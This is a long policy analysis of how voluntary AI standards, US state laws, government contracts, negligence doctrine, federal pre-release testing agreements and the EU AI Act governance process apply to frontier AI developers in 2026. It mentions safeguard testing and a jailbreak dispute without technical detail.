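None of these studies measured whether a pledge or policy reduced harm, and research on formal standards is not much better. In January 2026 NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (NIST GCR 26-069), a report it had commissioned from Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University. Lane (2026) found that there was no formal or shared method for measuring what AI standards achieve, partly because standards bodies often treat publication as the goal. The report does not necessarily represent NIST's views, and Lane presents it as a starting point for discussion.

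Lane's proposal begins with a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. One of Lane's examples is software that combines records from clinics, laboratories and insurers by matching those that belong to the same patient. Two files with a million rows each produce a trillion possible pairs, too many for people to check. A standard could help hospitals choose a suitable measure of the software's errors and report it in the same way.

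The inputs to such a standard are experts' time and existing research. The activities are drafting and voting, and the output is the published text. A standards body controls everything up to that point. The outcomes come next, chiefly that hospitals adopt the standard, followed by the goals, such as fewer harmful mistakes in patients' records. Setting out these steps in advance shows researchers what to measure at each one. If the mistakes continue, researchers can see whether hospitals never used the standard or used it without any benefit.

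Researchers also need a comparison group, because outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to a standard. In an invented example, hospitals that adopt the standard reduce their wrong matches from 40 to 22 per 10,000 records in a year, while similar hospitals that do not adopt it go from 38 to 30. Better software probably accounts for about eight of the adopters' reduction of 18, and the standard for the other ten. Economists call this method difference in differences.

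Even that estimate could be wrong, because the hospitals chose whether to adopt. Those that volunteer for a new standard may have better managers, who would have reduced errors faster anyway. The same problem would affect any simple comparison between AI developers with and without certificates. A hospital chain could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which of its hospitals start this year and which start next year. Lane warns that randomized trials can be very expensive and lists cheaper methods, such as matching each adopter with a similar organization that did not adopt.

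The researchers would have to collect data before the standard took effect. They would also need to check a sample of records by hand, since hospitals that adopt a standard for measuring errors may find more of them and so appear to get worse. Lane recommends that outside evaluators do the work, with advice from the people who will use the standard and those it will affect.

This approach is well established in medicine and development economics, but nobody has yet applied it to a standard. Lane is also more optimistic in places than the evidence supports. The report asserts that consensus standards written with their users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", but that claim should be tested by an evaluation, not assumed. More trust is not necessarily a good result. If a certificate makes customers more confident in a model that is no safer than before, they may give it more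 access than they should.

A study of the proposed INCITS standard on frontier AI risk would be much harder than one of hospital records. Lane notes that an evaluation may be impossible when there are too few cases, and there are only a dozen or so frontier developers. The worst harms are also rare. If the industry averaged one severe incident a year and a standard halved that rate, researchers would expect two or three incidents over five years instead of five. But even if the standard had no effect, there would be a 12% chance of seeing two or fewer. Researchers would need many more years of data to be confident, and the models would have changed completely by then.

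A more practical study would measure things that happen often and are closely connected to harm. Outside testers could record how long it takes them to get past each developer's safeguards, or how often they can reach model weights without permission. They could repeat the same attacks before and after a developer adopts the standard, and compare developers that adopt it at different times. This would be far better evidence than a count of certificates, though it would not prove that the standard had prevented a catastrophe.

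The testers would have to start before the standard is published. INCITS still appears to be drafting it, so they have time to record how developers work without it. Once companies start adapting to the expected text, it will be much harder to tell what the standard has changed.

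## How American law gives voluntary standards force

A company can freely stop following a voluntary standard unless a law, a contract or a court attaches consequences to doing so. For AI developers, those consequences are still modest. Texas offers a defence against fines to some companies that follow NIST's guidance. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they approach standards, and New York will too from January 2027. Older law on government contracts and negligence may turn out to matter more than any of these state laws.

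### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it followed a named standard or framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*; Texas Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains one. The act bans a short list of intentional wrongs, such as building an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Only the state attorney general can sue under it.

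A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through outside feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The other routes, including testing by a red team, don't require compliance with a framework.

The wording of the act does not support treating substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right, though some lawyers describe it that way. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's guide to the act, lists it as a separate defence, and Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, in effect does the same. A company that relied on this reading would be taking a chance.

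The defence also saves a company little money. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation within that time, so the defence matters mainly for violations that a company cannot or will not fix. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000. Because the act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the test for the defence by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas.

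Colorado tried a stronger approach in a 2024 act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Fryc explains that companies using high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognized equivalent.

The act also offered a defence, but a company had to discover and cure the violation as well as comply with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company could instead comply with another framework that the act or the attorney general designated. The Texas defence does not itself require a cure.

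Nobody used the Colorado defence, because the state replaced the act before it took effect. Legislators had postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

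The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and offer a human review of bad outcomes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it removes both the duty of reasonable care and the defences to it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

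Bills in other states would give developers much more protection. Fryc describes proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield developers from product liability claims if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice and filed a data sheet with the state. These bills would limit what injured people could recover, whereas the Texas defence limits only what the state can collect.

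### Disclosure duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, each of which must publish a frontier safety framework. In its summary of the law, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the framework as an account of how the company "has incorporated" national and international standards. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a weaker requirement, that a developer describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against it.

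A stronger provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises to follow a particular standard, breaking that standard can become a breach of state law. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but would not have stopped it from doing so.

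SB 53 has the awkward side effect of giving developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. It is much easier to catch a company running 40 tests after it promised 60 on a specified network than to catch it breaking a promise of "appropriate testing."

Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act rewritten to resemble SB 53, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The table compares the two laws, using the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and, for the penalties, a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

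| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure about standards | How the developer "approaches" incorporating them | "In detail", how it "handles" incorporating them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

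The larger difference may be who can fill in the details. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department could use its rulemaking power to specify what a detailed account of standards must contain.

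Both acts also allow federal guidance to become binding under state law. A state office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead, and it violates state law if it fails to do so. A voluntary NIST guideline could become enforceable in this way.

These laws mostly require what leading developers already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS covering developments up to June 2026, found that modest state bills modelled on industry practice had passed while more demanding ones had failed. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which CSIS described as recently approved, so that law may change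 developers' practices more.

### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement so far. New York's act and Colorado's new one have not taken effect, and no court appears to have ruled on the standards provisions in Texas or California. Because Texas has a notice period, a dispute there can also end with a private correction and no lawsuit.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The two sides disagreed about when the framework required those safeguards, a kind of dispute that loose drafting makes more likely.

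### Government contracts

A government can make a standard a condition of selling to it. For example, NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets security requirements for contractors' computers that hold sensitive government information, and the Defense Department makes these requirements binding through its contracts.

For years most contractors assessed themselves. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the score at −142, and the company did not correct its report until June 2023. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that deceive the government to get its money. The department has since begun phasing in outside certification for some contracts.

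An agency buying a frontier model could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or one day the tests in an INCITS standard. No general federal rule appears to require either yet. AI companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies must meet security controls that NIST wrote, but those controls protect the customer's data and do not limit what a model can do. Contract requirements also apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

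### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence law applies to every developer, whether or not it has signed anything. A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A voluntary standard can help a jury decide what reasonable care was.

In one case that Fryc cites, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child was hurt on playground equipment in South Carolina. The trial judge kept national playground safety guidelines from the jury because the school district had not adopted them. The appeals court ruled that the jury should have heard about them, since industry standards are "often highly probative" of what reasonable care requires. A plaintiff could make the same argument about NIST's framework against a developer that ignored it.

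A company that follows a standard can still be found at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their cargo. Most tugs had no such receivers, but the court found the tugs' owner at fault because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

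*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a monitoring tool costs $2 million a year and would cut the annual chance of an attack that does $500 million in damage from 3% to 2%. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year, so leaving it out is negligent on this test, even if no standard mentions it. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for a frontier model with much confidence.

Under strict liability, a company that was careful is still liable if its product is defective. Most states let juries consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective, but some do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), a Pennsylvania court upheld the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold met ANSI standards. Compliance can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, though Fryc lists cases in which compliance did not help because the company knew about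 a remaining danger and did nothing.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force", and Fryc writes that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. Both claims go further than the evidence behind them. The decisions Fryc cites on standards concern playgrounds, cars, tyres and other familiar products, and none applies NIST's AI framework. The principle will probably carry over to AI, but a case about a frontier model would also raise a difficult question of causation, especially if a criminal had used the model to cause the harm.

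### Incorporation by reference, and who can read the law

The strongest way to give a voluntary standard legal force is incorporation by reference, in which a law makes the standard compulsory by citing it. No American law appears to do this for frontier AI. A federal agency that incorporated a standard would normally have to cite a particular edition, and later editions would have no legal force until the agency amended its rule. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law by itself, but it means that updates are delayed by the agency as well as the committee.

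Incorporation also raises the question of whether people should have to pay to read rules they must obey. Federal law requires an incorporated standard to be "reasonably available", which does not necessarily mean free to download. Many standards bodies depend on sales and argue that free copies would leave them unable to pay for new standards.

Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, posted hundreds of incorporated standards online anyway. Three standards bodies sued in 2013, including the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that noncommercial posting of standards that are part of the law was fair use. The court left the copyrights in place and found no clear evidence that the free copies had damaged sales. A bill called the Pro Codes Act would let publishers keep their copyright if they put incorporated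 standards online for anyone to read. In a July 2024 House vote, the bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed.

NIST's guidelines are free, but ISO and INCITS sell their standards. If a paid standard for frontier AI became law, a hospital or security researcher would need access to it to check whether a developer was complying.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and dropped it. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court acts against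 it. Compliance with the June 2026 order on testing models before release is voluntary.

Some developers also want a single federal law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI supported the RAISE Act but preferred one national safety standard. What Congress puts in place of the state laws matters as much as whether it removes them. If Congress only cancelled SB 53, developers would no longer be legally required to follow their own frameworks. If it required them to meet a NIST-endorsed standard, the work of NIST and INCITS would have far more force than it does now. The federal law would also have to specify whether injured people could still sue for negligence.

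Congress has considered giving NIST such a role. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the testing centre, then called AISI, a statutory basis. It also approved the VET AI Act, which would have required NIST to write voluntary specifications for outside auditors of AI. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended, and no successor appears to have become law. Any bill now pending will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

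Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more AI legislation and closer questioning of the centre, now CAISSI, about its evaluations, standards work and independence. It also advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against what they tell regulators. That advice is sensible for each company, but it could leave the public with fewer and vaguer commitments.

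### One developer, three legal tests

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue follows NIST's framework and its generative AI profile. The developer also publishes a frontier safety framework, in which it promises to have outsiders test any model that might be able to break into a well-defended network.

In Texas, a developer's internal review finds that a product team has deliberately built a chatbot that urges users to break into other people's accounts. The developer can use the safe harbour because it substantially complies with the NIST profile. For a violation that cannot be fixed, this spares it a penalty of at most $200,000, which is less than its revenue for an hour. If its testers had found the chatbot first, it could have used the safe harbour whether or not it followed the profile.

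California requires the developer to publish how it approaches standards. For example, it might say that it organizes its risk work around NIST's framework and has no plans to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. When it releases a model, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. If it skips a test it promised to run, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong, and knowingly making a false claim that it ran the test is a second violation.

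Suppose criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital, and injured patients sue the developer for negligence. The Texas defence would not help, because it covers only the attorney general's actions under that act, and SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. The developer would cite its use of NIST's framework as evidence of care. The patients' lawyers would reply that NIST's framework has no pass mark, and that the developer skipped a test it had itself called necessary. The developer would also struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, since its own framework described such an attack.

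If the developer had run the test, added the safeguards and kept good records, it would have a much stronger defense. The patients could still argue that the developer left out an inexpensive precaution, as the tug owner did, or that its threshold was too high. They would also have to prove that the criminals would have failed without the model, and a jury might well decide for the developer on that point alone.

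### Do safe harbours improve safety or reward paperwork?

The case for safe harbours is that they give companies a reason to adopt good practices that customers are not asking for. A small company can also learn from them what the state expects, and may be less afraid to look for its own mistakes. The original Colorado defence was well designed in this respect, because a company had to find and fix a violation to qualify for it.

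A company may buy the cheapest compliance that a court will accept. If a set of policies costs $300,000, a serious testing programme costs $5 million, and either would earn the same defence, most companies will choose the policies. Kierans and colleagues warn against such box-ticking. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures coexisted with what the researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

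There is no direct evidence from AI on which effect is larger. Colorado repealed its defence before it took effect, and the Texas one is less than a year old. But the worry about paperwork seems stronger for frontier developers, since NIST's framework lets them set their own limit on risk. The Texas penalties are also too small to persuade a large company to spend millions on testing.

A better safe harbour would require an independent assessor to confirm that the developer had tested the model properly and applied the safeguards that the results showed were necessary. The developer would lose the protection if it hid an incident or ignored a danger it knew about. The safe harbour would also protect only against state penalties and punitive damages, so that injured people could still recover their losses. Otherwise, if the standard were weak, victims would have to pay for risks the developer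 had chosen to take.

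## Government testing of frontier models by voluntary agreement

American officials also use "voluntary" for agreements that an AI developer makes with the government outside any standards body. No committee votes on these agreements, and the public does not comment on them. The developer lets federal experts test its model, often before release, and in principle it can decline. In 2026 these agreements affected the release of frontier models more than any standard did, and became harder to describe as voluntary.

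### The testing agreements

The federal testing centre, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

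Developers often provide the centre with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write malicious code, testers learn that its safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the code. They need to know that too, because users may find a way around the refusal.

The centre's evaluations concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some of the work is on testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* describes plans to develop datasets and procedures with NIST for provoking unexpected behavior and misuse. If Microsoft and NIST publish the results, a standards committee could use them.

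In its announcement, NIST mentions no duty to delay the release of a model that does badly in testing. It expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer apparently still decides what to do about a bad result.

The public learns little from this testing. NIST announced the agreements without giving their terms, and most results stay private. In late 2024 NIST's centre, then called AISI, published joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The latest assessment on the centre's website covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone could download that model, so the centre needed no agreement to test it and had no partner's secrets to protect.

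A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals, which is a good reason to withhold parts of it. The centre could still publish which models it tested, for how long, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. Without that information, a customer cannot tell a thorough test from a brief one.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave two reasons that are in some tension: advanced AI raises national security problems that agencies must handle together, and "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle the industry. The order was a compromise between them. Stan (2026) notes in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for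 new models* that an earlier draft had a much longer review period.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold score. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

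The law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the 30 days run before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", not before the public release. These partners, which the government helps the developer choose, get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same model.

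Trump stated in the order that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to a commentary in Just Security, he could lawfully have created such a requirement only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government in court.

### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's delay

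The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model. Three days later the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, probably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

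*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists two grounds for the action: a general concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit.

Critics suspected another motive because Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over its attempt to keep some limits on military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration was using the law against a company it disliked. The dispute makes that suspicion reasonable but does not prove it. A serious jailbreak in a model this capable would be a good reason to act, and Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Outsiders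 would need the technical evidence on the jailbreak to judge.

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the change. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

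### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed to CBS News on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. The officials did not plan to publish the text, and only companies involved in the process would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

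Most of what outsiders know about the government's rules for voluntary testing comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rules cover closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit a nearly finished model, and the reviewers would keep it in a secure environment and log all access.

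One reported provision would limit the access that the developer's employees have to the model during the review. That would be valuable because it would limit internal use of the model before outsiders have tested it.

The exclusion of open models is a large gap, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. For now, a developer that publishes its model's weights apparently falls outside the review, though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials might include open models later. Chinese developers, which release many of the strongest open models, also have little reason to volunteer. The framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

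The framework's text was still secret in the autumn. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The White House has not explained the secrecy. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the hacking test, as it does for other test questions, but not for the rules on who may apply or how long a review lasts.

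### Is this licensing in practice?

In the Lawfare article, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has built a de facto licensing system, in which officials decide what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks no single step amounts to licensing, but that the action against Anthropic showed all other developers what might happen if they refused a request.

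The president's opponents are not the only ones making this complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A White House official rejected that description, saying the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

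Conner's description fits GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before a broad launch. It is less certain that a lasting system exists. Licensing applies to every release, but the public evidence covers only two companies over about four weeks, and the government legally compelled only one of them. More evidence may exist, but while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot know how often officials have asked a developer to wait or what they did when one refused.

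### Who controls the testing centre

The centre's results are useful only if people trust that officials have not adjusted them to suit a policy or a company. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

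The Information had reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months before.

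A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This is the closest thing to an official explanation. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House sent a general statement about American leadership instead of answering its specific questions.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is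 now acting director.

The centre never had much formal protection from political pressure. It was already part of a department under a political appointee, and Congress does not appear to have given it its own statutory basis. Reporting to the White House would leave it less protected, because the same officials would then oversee the tests, promote American AI and negotiate with the developers. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

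### Compared with a standard and a regulation

The table compares the federal framework, as far as its contents are known, with the two other ways of setting rules for frontier developers.

| | Voluntary federal framework | Consensus standard | Federal regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | None; the hacking test is classified | Draft open to public review; final text usually on sale | Free to read, apart from some standards it cites |
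| Who may take part | Developers that the government briefs; others may not know enough to apply | Any affected party that can spare the money and time | Anyone can comment, but the agency decides |
| Equal treatment | No public rule to compare cases against | One text for every company | One rule for every company it covers |
| Appeal | None known; the order creates no enforceable rights | To the standards developer, then ANSI, mainly on procedure | To a court |
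| Consequence of refusal | None stated, but companies may fear retaliation | None, unless a law, contract or court adds one | Legal penalties |

It is difficult to tell whether the government treats companies equally, because no published rule explains its choices. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's policy in June as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Anthropic had to withdraw its models, whereas OpenAI only had to delay a wider launch. The difference may have been justified, since Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and the government had raised a particular flaw. With a written rule, Anthropic could have checked whether officials would have treated a competitor the same way.

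Some smaller companies told Nolan about a different worry, that customers might come to prefer models that look "government-approved", which would favour the large developers in the briefing room. INCITS has problems with balance too, but a small developer can at least read the membership rules, pay the fee and vote in a committee.

The main advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The centre has tested some models before release without waiting for Congress to pass a law or a committee to agree on a method. Its testers can also change a test as soon as it becomes too easy. No American standards body examines unreleased models, and even if a standard called for such tests, someone with the necessary access and expertise would still have to run them.

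Voluntary agreements have disadvantages when the two sides disagree. Officials might, for example, ask a developer to hold back a model for another month because of a classified test result. If they were acting under a regulation, they would have to cite their legal power and give reasons, and the developer could ask a judge to review the decision, though the case might take longer than the delay. If a consensus standard required the delay, the developer could read the clause and decide whether to keep following the standard. Under the federal framework, the developer could refuse, but it would have to guess whether the government would respond with export controls. Most companies would probably wait the month, and the public might never learn that officials had asked.

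## Standards under binding law in the European Union, and national bodies in Britain and China

The European Union (EU) gives standards a defined legal role in its rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, binds companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The act sets many requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Companies don't have to follow those standards, but doing so makes it easier to show that they comply with the law. Britain has a similar legal mechanism but no AI statute to use it with. Chinese regulators apply nominally voluntary standards when deciding which chatbots can be released to the public.

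### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for these systems. Article 15 requires the maker of CV-sorting software to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the act does not give a figure or a way to measure it.

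A harmonised standard is supposed to supply that detail. The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies. For the AI Act, it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from more than 20 countries join it through their national bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The national bodies comment on each draft and normally vote on the final text.

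A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only after the Commission confirms that it satisfies the act and cites it in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. Article 40 then creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

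Suppose an authority suspects that the CV-sorting software wrongly rejects older applicants. If the maker followed a cited standard on accuracy and bias, the authority has to prove that the software still breaks the law. A maker that used its own method has to persuade the authority that the method was good enough. The maker can cite expert opinions or industry guides, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that these carry no presumption of conformity.

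For some products, whether a company follows the harmonised standards also determines whether an outsider checks the system. Under Article 43, a company that sells facial recognition can assess its own product if it has fully applied the standards. Otherwise it must pay an independent assessor, which the law calls a notified body. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standards, but it also makes a weak standard more harmful, because a company that follows it can avoid an outside check.

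An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings none of these benefits. The Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so it asked for a new standard. EN 18286 is the first standard written for the act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July, and the Commission cited it in the *Official Journal* on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management-system standard that covers matters such as documentation and control of an AI system over its life.

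### Why the standards were late

The table compares the original timetable with what happened.

| Step | Original date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One published and cited; the rest still in development in October |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
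| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Began on time |
| Request for standards on general-purpose models | None set | None made by October |

The Commission made its request in May 2023, 14 months before the EU published the final act, so the committee began writing standards while the law's wording could still change. The Commission revised the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but JTC 21's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards.

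In the slides, JTC 21 blamed the technical difficulty of writing first-of-their-kind standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The third reason is a problem for anyone who wants broader participation. The newcomers included some of the people whom critics say standards bodies lack, but they needed time to learn the work and the committee had little.

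In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, telling JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the national bodies supported it during the public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. A mistake found during the enquiry might therefore be published and not corrected until then.

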